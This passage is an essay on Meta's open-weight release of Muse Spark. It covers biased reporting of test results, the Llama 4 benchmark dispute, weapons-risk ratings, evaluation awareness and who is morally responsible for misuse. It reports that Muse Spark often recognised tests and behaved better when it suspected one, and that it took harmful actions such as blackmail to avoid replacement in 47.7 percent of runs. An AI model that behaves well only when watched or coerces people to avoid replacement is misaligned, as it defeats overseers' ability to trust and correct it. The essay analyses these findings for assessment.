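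When an assessor cannot rule out a backdoor by testing, the remaining evidence concerns whether the people who trained the model had a motive to plant one, and whether somebody else could have slipped poisoned documents into the training data. Meta would gain little from sabotaging its own users and would lose a great deal if anyone found out. That is a reasonable ground for confidence, but it is a judgement about Meta. A backdoor mainly threatens people who rely on the model, such as a firm that installs code the model wrote, and has little to do with whether a criminal can get help with a weapon.

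The developer also knows about its unpublished tests and unreleased versions of the model. It can see that an ability appeared midway through training, or that a safeguard worked on one version and failed on three others.

Finally, some tests are too expensive for most outsiders to run. Running a model as large as Muse Spark Open takes costly machines, and retraining it takes more. Trials with human volunteers need recruits, supervision and months of work. Tests on biological weapons also need specialists and material that few people should have. Meta used consultants in biological and chemical security for its own tests. A university group can easily measure how often a model refuses a dangerous question, but it is much harder for them to measure whether an answer would have helped the person asking.

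### Reporting the best of five tries

An invented example shows how much undisclosed test results can matter. Suppose half of all models are unsafe. A safe model always passes a certain test, and an unsafe one passes by luck 10 percent of the time. Among models that pass, the proportion that are unsafe is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

A pass has therefore reduced the chance of danger from 50 percent to 9 percent.

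Suppose the developer runs the test five times, with slightly different questions or settings, and reports only the best result. If the tries are independent, the chance that an unsafe model passes at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Putting 0.41 in place of 0.1 in the formula gives a 29 percent chance that the model is unsafe. The reported pass is real, but the model is about three times as likely to be unsafe as a reader would think.

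Usually the reader does not know whether the developer reported one try or the best of five, so the developer's reputation affects the estimate. If the reader considers the two equally likely, an unsafe model gets a favourable report about 25 percent of the time, and a model with such a report has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. That estimate should be closer to 9 percent if the developer has a record of publishing bad results along with good ones, and closer to 29 percent if it has a record of hiding bad ones.

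| Evidence | Chance that an unsafe model produces it | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One test, reported whatever the result | 10% | 9% |
| Developer's best of five | 41% | 29% |
| Developer's report, equally likely to be one try or the best of five | 25% | 20% |
| Independent retest of the released file, ignoring the developer's report | 10% | 9% |
| Developer's best of five and a pass in an independent retest | 4% | 4% |

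An independent tester can remove the problem by running the test once on the released file and publishing the result. If the reader uses that result instead of the developer's report, the chance that the model is dangerous returns to 9 percent, however dishonest the developer is. Using both reports reduces it to 4 percent, but only if an unsafe model would not pass both tests for the same reason.

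The tester also has to be candid. Real tests, unlike the one in the example, sometimes fail safe models, so a rival that ran five tests and published only the worst result could make a safe model look dangerous.

### The Llama 4 benchmark dispute

In April 2025 Meta did something close to reporting its best try, though on a test of popularity rather than safety. When it released the Llama 4 models Scout and Maverick, it advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second. Meta disclosed in a note in its announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version".

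The version on LMArena differed from the one Meta had published. People who compared the two noticed that the LMArena version wrote longer, chattier answers with many emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena then tested the published version, which came 32nd.

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the release. LMArena disputed parts of their account. If a developer in the invented example reported the best of 27 tries, a pass would leave a 49 percent chance that the model was dangerous, almost no better than having no test. The comparison is loose because Meta's versions were different models rather than repeated tries of one, but choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates quality in both cases.

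Outsiders corrected the LMArena ranking within about a week because they had the weights, as the evidence claim would predict. The correction was unusually easy because LMArena already had the website, the voters and the rival models, whereas no comparable crowd of volunteers exists to judge whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

A second accusation was harder to settle. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics alleged Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. Outsiders could not inspect the training data because Meta had disclosed neither the datasets nor how it processed them. They could write new questions of similar difficulty and see whether the model scored lower on them, but a lower score would not show whether the answers had got into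 the training data deliberately or by accident.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had recently left Meta after disagreements over the company's direction, so he may not be a neutral witness, but his account fits what LMArena found.

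The episode is evidence about how Meta reported results at the time, and it does not show that Llama 4 was dangerous. It gives readers a reason to put less weight on favourable results that only Meta could produce. That reason is weaker now because Meta reorganised its AI laboratories after the dispute and brought in Wang to lead them, but it still applies because the company and its chief executive are the same.

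### How Muse Spark went from "high risk" to a public download

The case of Muse Spark is more important because the tests concerned weapons. Meta judged the model under a policy that it has revised twice. It published the first version in February 2025, and *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* describes this as a first iteration that the company expected to change. In April 2026 Meta renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and added the risk that people lose control of an AI system. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), its standards apply to open, API and closed releases. By October Meta was using a Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

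Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes the tests behind the original rating. To find out what the model could do, Meta made a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse. Specialists set it tasks based on the obstacles that normally stop people from carrying out a chemical or biological attack, and graded whether its answers might enable someone to get past them. They rated its answers at least "possibly enabling" on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks on planning and carrying out an attack. The model also did substantially better than human experts on some laboratory troubleshooting tests.

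Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and rated it "high risk" for chemistry and biology. Meta rated the model with safeguards "moderate or lower" and launched it in its own chatbot, Meta AI.

An unnamed open-weight model took the same tests and reached the same grade on 8, 9 and 12 tasks. If it was as capable as those figures suggest, publishing Muse Spark might have added little to what people could already download. However, there were few tasks, and an assessor would need to know which model it was and whether both models did well on the same steps.

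Meta limited its conclusion to the chatbot. It did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed "a user without access to model weights", and it postponed a full assessment of entirely new biological weapons until a future deployment made one necessary. These decisions were reasonable for a chatbot without an API, but they left out questions that an open release would raise.

In May, Wang said that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release. The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, did not clearly strengthen the case for opening the series. In July, Meta added hacking to chemistry and biology as areas where it could not rule out "high risk" before safeguards. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, up from 65.4 percent for its predecessor.

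Meta launched version 1.2 as a closed model in early August. Patience (2026) points out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that five days later Meta promised to publish the weights. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* says they were due "in the coming weeks". Meta released the weights on 15 October with additional safety training and a model card, but it had yet to publish the full evaluation report.

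Changing one's mind is not a fault, and the May statement and the October decision could both have been correct. The published model might contain less knowledge about weapons than its predecessors. Meta might have retrained it on dangerous material and found the result still not dangerous enough to matter. Other open-weight models had improved since May, so the release might have added less risk than it would have then. Or the new framework might have had a different threshold.

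The model would be less hazardous if it had lost dangerous knowledge, but if only the threshold had changed, the hazard would be the same and Meta would just be more willing to accept it. The extra safety training alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because refusals are easy to remove. The most useful evidence would be scores on the April weapons tasks for a version of Muse Spark Open deliberately retrained for harm.

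The timing of Meta's reports also matters. Meta launched the first Muse Spark on 8 April, twenty days before the date on its full report. If the report had revealed a problem, Meta could have changed or withdrawn the service. In October it published a file that nobody can withdraw, again before the full report. The earliest downloaders, and anyone their use of the file might affect, had to rely on the model card and Meta's assurances.

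In August Meta also announced a new governance arrangement for model releases involving its independent board members, according to Patience. This could be valuable because the board members could see failed tests and unreleased versions that outsiders cannot. How much confidence the arrangement deserves depends on whether they see those results and can refuse a release.

### Which of the April safeguards came with the download

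In April, Meta reported "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured." It used almost the same words in October. But the April safeguards protected a chatbot that Meta ran, and only some of them can be included in a file of model weights.

The download included the effects of data filtering and safety training, because both act through the weights. It did not include Meta's product guardrails, automatic monitoring of live traffic, measures to deter people who repeatedly made malicious requests, or long-term analysis of users' behaviour.

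The difference between testing a complete chatbot and testing the model alone affects Meta's most impressive figures. On BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, Meta AI refused 98.0 percent, while the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 refused 21.2 and 13.3 percent. Meta ran this test on the complete chatbot, so the 98 percent does not show how often the model alone would have refused.

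Another result in the same report suggests that the gap could be large. The model alone refused 11.0 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions, while the faster version of the chatbot refused 30.3 percent. The surrounding system evidently caused many of the chatbot's refusals.

Meta did not describe all of its safeguards in the report because it thought full disclosure would help people get round them. This secrecy makes sense for a service, but outsiders then have to trust Meta about how well the undisclosed safeguards work. They have less need to trust Meta about the published model, because it comes without those safeguards and they can test it themselves.

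Other people can also retrain what is left. The software project PyTorch, whose tools Meta recommends for this, announced support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the day of the release. Six months before the release, Meta had been able to leave retraining out of its assessment.

### When a model recognises that it is being tested

Independent tests are less informative if a model behaves better during tests than at other times. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined the first Muse Spark before its release and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had ever seen. The model often described a scenario as an "alignment test", sometimes mentioning Apollo by name, and reasoned that it should behave well because someone was checking.

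In the earlier example, suppose an unsafe model recognises half of all tests and always behaves well in those. It then passes 55 percent of the time, and a model that passes still has a 35 percent chance of being unsafe. An independent retest does not help if the model recognises it as a test just as easily. The same behaviour will mislead even an honest developer and an independent tester.

Meta had another AI model review Muse Spark's written reasoning and mark each sample in which the reasoning described the situation as a possible test. It marked 17.6 percent of samples from public benchmarks and 1.0 percent from Meta's unpublished ones. Muse Spark's training data may have included descriptions of the public benchmarks, or Meta's own scenarios may have been more realistic.

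Meta then compared the model's behaviour in samples with and without suspicion. It reported a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or affected the decision to launch. In all three, the model did better when it suspected a test:

- On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, it correctly declined to answer 82 percent of the time when suspicious and 57 percent otherwise.
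- On questions about missing charts, it invented an answer 14 percent of the time when suspicious and 32 percent otherwise.
- On conflicting instructions, it scored 0.87 when suspicious and 0.82 otherwise.

The fraction "3 of 20" makes the effect look rarer than the evidence warrants. Some of the 20 evaluations contained no expressed suspicion, so they could not have shown an effect. Meta's direct comparison covered ten evaluations, and in two of those, suspicion appeared in only three samples, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

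The three differences may also overstate the effect. A question obviously designed to catch a stereotype is easy to recognise as a test and easy to answer correctly, so suspicion and good behaviour could occur together without one causing the other. Meta acknowledged this, and also that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so in its reasoning.

The findings cast more doubt on some of Meta's conclusions than on others. In its tests of dangerous abilities, which matter most for judging what a criminal could get from the weights, Meta found that the model almost never expressed awareness of being tested and showed little sign of deliberately underperforming. Evaluation awareness is more troubling for a firm that wants to let the model work unsupervised, because the firm needs to know how the model behaves when it does not think anyone is checking.

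Muse Spark Open is a later, retrained model, so the April figures may not apply to it. Anyone can check, and having the weights makes this easier than with a closed model. Meta could not compare Muse Spark's awareness of being tested with that of competitors' models because it had no access to their full reasoning. Researchers with an open model's weights can read all of its reasoning and intervene in its calculations. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model derived from Llama to behave differently when it classified its situation as a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it would in ordinary use, even when they told it in the prompt that it was being tested.

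### Which parts of Meta's conduct bear on the model

Meta's testing practice affects how much a favourable result for Muse Spark Open means. The record so far is mixed but better than the Llama 4 episode would suggest. Meta tested the first Muse Spark without refusals, brought in Apollo and published results that made the model look bad. In one, attackers who kept adapting their prompts over a conversation succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.7 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. Meta would probably have left that out if it were reporting only its best tries.

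Meta's disclosure also counts as evidence. Meta has published reports on successive versions, including the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a mode it added in June. In the April report, Meta promised further reports if it deployed the model in substantially different contexts. Publishing the weights is about as different a context as possible, so the October report is a good test of that promise.

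An assessor should also look at how Meta responds to faults. One test puts an AI agent in a situation where it can avoid being replaced only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. In April, Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7 percent of runs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. By July, the rate for Muse Spark 1.1 was 1.1 percent, so Meta evidently took the problem seriously. But the test is public, and the original model was good at recognising public tests, so outsiders would need to try new scenarios to learn how much of the improvement is real.

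Upkeep matters mainly to people who build on the model. *Life After Llama* reports that developers who had built projects on Llama were worried when Meta made the first Muse Spark closed, since they could no longer count on a successor that corrected Llama's faults. Meta has not removed that uncertainty. In September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

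Other complaints about Meta concern its social networks. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen disclosed unpublished internal research in which Meta found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. This has no direct bearing on what Muse Spark Open can do.

One indirect argument is that a company that kept quiet about inconvenient research in one business is more likely to do so in another, because the same senior people face similar incentives. If so, a reader should trust Meta's favourable safety results less.

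The argument is sound, but the invented example suggests that its effect is limited. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the developer ran the test five times and reported only the best result. After a favourable report, the reader should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 12 percent. If the developer's conduct elsewhere raises the reader's suspicion to 50 percent, the chance of danger rises to 20 percent. Even if the reader were certain that the developer had been selective, it would rise only to 29 percent. Once an independent tester has run the test on the released file, the reader can ignore the developer's report, and the developer's conduct elsewhere makes no difference.

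The suspicion should be modest at first. Different people ran the Instagram research and the Muse Spark tests, and the AI team has published embarrassing results that the social-media side would have preferred to keep private. But both groups answer to Mark Zuckerberg, whose view of open release has changed. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). He now calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone*. A chief executive who believes that wide distribution makes the world safer may accept a more dangerous release than one who does not.

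Meta's rules for how its chatbots talk to children could be evidence about its models. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Staff and contractors used these rules when building and training the chatbots, so the rules could have affected the weights of models trained under them. An outsider can check by posing as a child in conversation with a model, and its responses are much better evidence than the document.

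The document is also evidence about Meta's internal review, because legal, policy and engineering staff approved it. Anyone relying on similar reviewers to decide whether a model is fit to publish has some reason to worry. Such reviewers would not necessarily make the same kind of mistake about biological weapons, where the company has outside specialists and far less commercial interest in granting users' requests.

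Lobbying is even weaker evidence. In 2025 Meta put tens of millions of dollars into political groups that support candidates friendly to the AI industry, and it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models. A company might do both because it had something to hide or because it thought the rules were bad. Other companies with very different testing practices also lobby. The lobbying would matter more if it blocked laws requiring developers to disclose test results, since assessors would then have to rely more on developers to disclose them voluntarily.

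### Company ratings and model tests

Several organisations rate AI companies' conduct, though a rating may not replace examining that conduct piece by piece. Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores what companies disclose about their main models. In the 2025 edition, Meta scored 31 out of 100 for Llama 4, down from 60 in 2024. The thirteen companies averaged about 41, and IBM, which also publishes open-weight models, scored 95.

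A high score on the index means that a company has disclosed a lot, which can include bad news or an admission that it doesn't know something. According to Stanford CRFM, a company earns the point for disclosing how it treats the workers who label its data even if it says that it doesn't know. A company can also miss a point despite disclosing related information. Meta published the processor hours used to train Llama 4 but got no point, because the index required the number of calculations. It did earn a point for disclosing carbon emissions, which have no bearing on misuse.

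The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which independent experts grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, present harms, governance and plans for controlling much more capable AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, while Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI received a D. The edition came out four months before Muse Spark, so the experts could not have considered Meta's newer reports.

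Model tests and developer grades measure quite different things. The Future of Life Institute's grade for Meta is the same for Muse Glimmer and the much more capable Muse Spark Open. Nobody could have learned from Z.ai's D that GLM-5.3 would be better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model.

A test result for one file does not show what the developer left out, how it will respond to the next fault report or whether its next release will be as well tested. The ratings help somewhat with those questions, and their individual parts are more useful than the total. Someone worried about backdoors should look at the points for training data, and someone deciding how far to believe a developer's own weapons tests should look at its record on risk assessment. A hospital that finds two models equally good in testing could sensibly choose the one from the company with the better record of correcting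 faults, because it may need those corrections for years.

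## Who is morally responsible for misuse of published weights

Even exact knowledge of how dangerous a model is and how carefully its developer tested it would not settle who is to blame when a criminal uses it. According to the responsibility claim, once weights are public, the people who misuse them are morally responsible for the misuse and the developer is not.

### The argument from a free act

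The claim rests on a short argument:

1. A person who misuses a published model acts freely and knows what they are doing.
2. A free and informed act by one person breaks the chain of responsibility that would otherwise link the harm to an earlier person's act.
3. So the developer is not to blame for the misuse.

This argument covers only deliberate misuse. A clinic that passes on a wrong drug dose because it trusted a model acts freely but does not know the dose is wrong, so the first premise is false for such accidents.

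The second premise comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They noticed that people do not count everything necessary for an event as its cause. A waiter who lays a knife on a table makes a stabbing possible, but nobody says the waiter caused it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* adds the example of a forest fire. If a breeze spreads a small fire, the person who lit it has still burned down the forest. If the fire spreads only because a stranger pours petrol on it, the stranger's act breaks the causal chain between lighting the fire and the forest burning down.

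*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, quotes the rule that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person means to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not working together. In 2007 Britain's highest court relied on this rule when it held that a man who had supplied heroin to an adult, who then injected it and died, had not caused the death.

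That case helps developers less than it seems to. The supplier of a dangerous drug escaped responsibility for what another adult did with it, but the man who died had chosen to take it. Respect for people's choices gives less reason to excuse whoever supplied a hacker who encrypts a hospital's records, because the hospital did not choose to be attacked.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Hart and Honoré thought a voluntary act might not break the causal chain if the first person had given the second a reason for it, such as a bribe, or had provided an opportunity that people commonly exploit to do harm. Someone who leaves a car unlocked in an area full of thieves shares responsibility if it is stolen, although the thief acts freely.

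Publishing a model's weights gives people an opportunity to commit crimes, though not a reason to. People do remove refusals from open-weight models and share the altered versions, but removing refusals is not itself a harm, and few crimes involving open-weight language models have been confirmed so far. A developer can be nearly certain that somebody will remove its model's refusals, but much less certain that somebody will then use the model to attack a hospital. How foreseeable such an attack is depends mainly on what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

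The exception for opportunities may be circular, according to the notes. People decide whether an opportunity was risky enough to count by asking whether it was negligent to provide it, yet they were tracing the cause partly to find out who was negligent. If so, the criminal's free act cannot show that a developer took enough care, and people have to settle that question separately.

Joel Feinberg proposed a different rule, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* adopts. The more expectable a person's action is, the less it cuts the link to whoever prompted it, even if the action is voluntary. The article applies this rule to the case of a woman who poured acid over her sleeping former lover. After long suffering, he requested and received euthanasia in Belgium. His request was voluntary, informed and carefully considered, so Hart and Honoré's rule would seem to clear her of responsibility for his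 death. The Court of Appeal nevertheless allowed a jury to consider murder, though the jury did not convict her of it. Under Feinberg's rule the link holds, because only an extreme injury could have led a man who had clung to life to ask for euthanasia.

Feinberg's approach gives reasons both for and against holding a developer responsible for misuse of published weights. With enough downloads, some misuse can be expected, and a developer that can expect it has a reason to take care. But the developer does almost nothing to prompt the crime. A ransomware gang attacks out of greed, and the weights only give it a means. The second premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, although it is right that the attack is the gang's act and not the developer's.

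### What survives someone else's free act

A person can be responsible for a harm by helping to cause it, being to blame for it, being complicit in someone else's wrong, or having had a duty to prevent it. Another person's free act affects these kinds of responsibility differently.

A developer that publishes weights contributes causally to every crime someone commits with them, even if the criminal's act "breaks the chain" between the developer and the harm. Breaking the chain limits whom people hold responsible, but it doesn't change what caused the harm. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Hart and Honoré's book, gives the example of a police officer who comes to investigate a burglary and steals the householder's wallet. The law would not normally hold the burglar responsible for the loss of the wallet, but he contributed to it, because the officer would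 not otherwise have been in the house.

A person is to blame for a decision if they should have decided differently, given what they knew or should have known at the time. A developer is still to blame for the misuse of its published weights if it could have foreseen that misuse and failed to take reasonable care.

Complicity means contributing to someone else's wrong, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for what others do if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their part made a difference. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* applies this to the airmen who bombed Dresden. An airman may have had no effect on the number of dead, but he has a moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa does not. A developer that publishes weights for general use does not intend to take part in anyone's crime, so Kutz's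 principle does not cover it. Lawson (2013) would extend the principle to people who take part knowingly, and that version might cover the developer.

Whether a developer is morally responsible for misuse of its published weights depends on how much it has to know about the misuse. Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021) describes a trader who sells a gun to a man she knows wants to kill a particular person with it. She does not want the victim to die, but she knows whom she is helping and what he plans to do. A developer usually knows only that some of the many people who download its weights will have bad purposes. It is more like a trader who sells to anyone without asking questions. That trader is less involved in any one killing, but there is still something wrong with how she runs her shop.

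Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin have worked out the conditions in more detail. As Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, summarises them, an accomplice must act voluntarily and contribute causally to the wrong. The accomplice must also have known, or been in a position where they should have known, that the other person was doing or planning wrong and that their own act would contribute. They need not share the wrongdoer's aims. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, then make the degree of blame depend on four things:

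blame for complicity = *f*(badness of the wrong, responsibility for contributing, size of the contribution, shared purpose)

An accomplice who could not have known they were contributing to a wrong bears no responsibility for contributing, and so no blame. An accomplice who shares the wrongdoer's purpose is more to blame. In one example, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. The person who acts last is therefore not always the most to blame. A criminal can be fully to blame for misusing a model, and others can still be to blame too.

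Another person's free choice to do harm threatens a duty to prevent that harm less than it threatens other kinds of responsibility, because the prospect of such a choice is often what creates the duty. Pharmacists, for example, lock up opioids because thieves might choose to steal them. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that everybody has reason to care about preventing wrongs, whoever commits them, but that people are usually best placed to prevent their own. A developer, though, is very well placed to prevent others from misusing its model until it publishes the weights, after which it can do little.

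According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi by default assigns full moral responsibility to everyone whose act was causally relevant to a harm, whatever they intended. Good reasons can override this default. The paper finds less basis for blaming the makers of AI hacking tools when they could not reasonably have foreseen the result or lacked the power to prevent it, for instance because a user later connected the tool to a different language model. With those limits, Floridi's theory is a sensible way to decide who owes an explanation, but it gives little guidance on how much to blame each person.

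### One attack and four actors

Suppose a developer publishes a model after its own tests have shown that the model can break into poorly defended networks once its refusals are removed. Removing them takes a day and costs a few thousand dollars. A hobbyist does this and posts the altered copy for people who dislike being refused. A hosting site stores it among two million other models and receives no complaint about it. A criminal downloads the copy, breaks into a hospital's network and encrypts the records for ransom.

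| Actor | Causal contribution | Complicity | Blame | Duty to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supplied the hacking ability | Yes if knowledge is enough, no if it takes intent | Considerable, unless the benefits justified the release | Heaviest before publication |
| Hobbyist | Removed the refusals | Yes if they should have known what the model could do | Some, and much more if they advertised to criminals | Check what the altered model can do before posting it |
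| Host | Distributed the copy | Doubtful, since it knew nothing of this copy | Little before a complaint | Look for obviously dangerous models and act on complaints |
| Criminal | Carried out the attack | None, as the main wrongdoer | Full | Not to attack |

The developer's responsibility depends most on what it could have known. If it had tested thoroughly and found nothing, and someone discovered a year later how to bring out the ability used in the attack, the developer would have contributed just as much but would not be complicit. If it had found nothing because it had not tested, its ignorance would be no excuse. Lepora and Goodin hold people responsible for what they "could and should have known". By that standard, a developer gains nothing by avoiding tests, which removes the incentive that worried Narayanan and Kapoor.

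How hard it is to remove the refusals also matters. If it takes a specialist team and ten million dollars, the developer can reasonably rely on the refusals to stop an ordinary criminal, and whoever removes them contributes far more to the attack. If it takes ten minutes, the developer has in effect published the version without refusals, and should decide whether to publish on that basis.

A warning reduces the developer's blame only if it helps somebody avoid the harm. If the developer had told hospitals a month earlier which flaws its model could exploit, some would have fixed them. Forbidding crime in the licence helps much less. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), when Meta was asked about uses in fields such as health care and criminal justice, it pointed to its guides for downstream developers and to the uses that its Llama 2 policy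 prohibited. No model maker was known to have gone to court to enforce such terms, according to the paper. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) found that the Llama 2 guide placed "a huge amount of trust" in downstream developers and was too vague to help even the well-meaning ones much. A better guide would have helped the firm in New America's example, which was building a chatbot to compare colleges, but it would not have protected the hospital. A warning can even count against a developer, because it proves that the developer foresaw the danger.

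Suppose the model had also helped a thousand other hospitals find and repair flaws. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity always counts against an act but that other considerations can outweigh it, so the release might have been right on balance. To justify the release, the benefits would have to depend on the weights being public, since hospitals that could have used a closed service gain little from a download. The developer would still owe the harmed hospital an explanation, and perhaps help in recovering its records, because the benefits went to other hospitals.

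### The replacement argument

The developer might say that another company would soon have published an equally capable model, so the hospital would have suffered the attack anyway.

Bernard Williams made a chemist called George the standard example of this reasoning. In the version retold in *Against Utilitarianism*, George has a family, poor health and no work, and an older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes chemical warfare. The colleague replies that the research will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone likely to pursue it with greater zeal. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being that results, would tell George to take the job. Williams objects that this ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

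If Williams is right, the replacement argument cannot be a complete defence, because it matters that this developer, rather than another, supplied the criminal. A utilitarian can answer that this concern is self-indulgent, since the attack would harm the hospital just as much if the criminal had used another developer's model.

George also has a better excuse than most developers. The laboratory has one vacancy, so by taking the job he keeps out his zealous rival. But after a developer publishes a model, a more careless company can still publish its own, and criminals will use whichever suits them. The developer has George's excuse only if its release leads a rival to cancel or delay a worse one.

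Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, considers harms that would have happened whatever any one person did. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman's shot changed the outcome, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He assigns responsibility to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting otherwise.

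Suppose developers A and B each publish a model capable of the hospital attack, and each would have done so whatever the other did. A says B's model would have made the attack possible anyway, and B says the same about A's. The hospital would have been safe if both had held back. On Parfit's account, they are therefore in the position of the gunmen, and both acted wrongly unless the benefits justified publishing.

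The answer changes if B publishes only because A's model is already out, and B's model brings large benefits without adding to the danger. B would have held back if A had, so the smallest group contains only A. In a parallel case from Parfit, one man has given another a fatal poison, and a third person then saves somebody else's life by an act that also kills the poisoned man a few minutes early. Parfit thinks the third person acts rightly and the poisoner is the real murderer. A developer can therefore have a good defence if others had already released such a model, but not if they merely would have released one anyway.

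Katz and Gardner disagree about whether a person can contribute to a harm without making a difference to it. Katz thinks a person can, and gives the example of a motion that needs three votes and gets four. No single vote was necessary, yet each helped pass the motion. He admits that when the numbers are very large, such a contribution may be too small to settle whether the act was wrong. Gardner argues that complicity requires making a difference, but that an accomplice does this by affecting what the main wrongdoer does. The disagreement may matter little in the hospital case, because the model a criminal uses often affects how quickly, cheaply or successfully the attack goes.

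Parfit later changed his mind about groups. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) argues that only individuals can be blamed, and that their blame depends on what they intended and what they had reason to believe. A gunman who does not know about the other gunman's shot has every reason to think that his own will kill, so he is to blame whatever the other does. By the same reasoning, the replacement argument is only as good as the evidence the developer had for it when publishing the weights.

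That evidence usually concerns how likely a rival is to publish an equivalent model, and how soon. Suppose that publishing a model would lead to one serious attack a month for a year, twelve in total. If the developer doesn't publish, there is a 75 percent chance that a rival publishes an equivalent model after four months, which leaves time for eight attacks, and a 25 percent chance that nobody does. The expected number of attacks without the developer's release is then 0.75 × 8 = 6. The release therefore adds six expected attacks, even though the developer was probably right that somebody else would have published.

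Gomes offers some evidence that restrictions send people to other suppliers. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that their organisations' employees were using prohibited public AI tools. People get round a ban when a substitute is available. But the replacement argument depends on there being a substitute for a new model with unusual abilities, and the survey does not show that there is one.

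When several developers publish because each expects the others to, they can end up with a result that none of them wanted. A developer that holds back alone may lose the benefits of its release without preventing any attacks. In his 1984 chapter, Parfit says that a person in this position should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and should persuade the group to do so if they can. So a developer that sincerely believes its rivals leave it no choice has reason to propose common limits to them, and its excuse is weaker if it has never tried.

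### The problem of many hands

Even setting substitutes aside, responsibility for the hospital attack can seem to belong to nobody because so many people were involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing, with the Therac-25 radiation machine as one of her examples. The problem can also arise within a single developer, where an engineer may know how easily the model's refusals can be removed while the executive who approves the release sees only a summary.

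In a closed service, one company often trains the model, runs it and builds the application, whereas publishing the weights spreads this work over more organisations. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, warns that responsibilities can be neglected when organisations with different incentives and knowledge fill these roles. It sets out fifteen measures and names who should carry out each. An agreed list like this makes it harder for a developer, a modifier and a host each to say that a measure was someone else's job.

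*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues) recommends that developers state which safety practices they carry out themselves and which they leave to others. But a developer can delegate a job only to someone who will do it, and a criminal running the model will not do the filtering.

It is also a mistake to divide responsibility by the number of people involved. Parfit imagines four people whose combined weight on a platform will lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. If any of them stays away, all the miners die. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty other people alone. If each rescuer counted as saving only twenty-five miners, this person ought to leave, and fifty more people would die than necessary. Parfit concludes that each of the four saves all hundred, with the others' help. Similarly, if the hospital attack needed the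 developer, the hobbyist, the host and the criminal, each helped to cause the whole attack, and adding a fifth participant would not make anyone's part smaller. They differ in blame because they knew different things and had different aims.

### Duties before and after release

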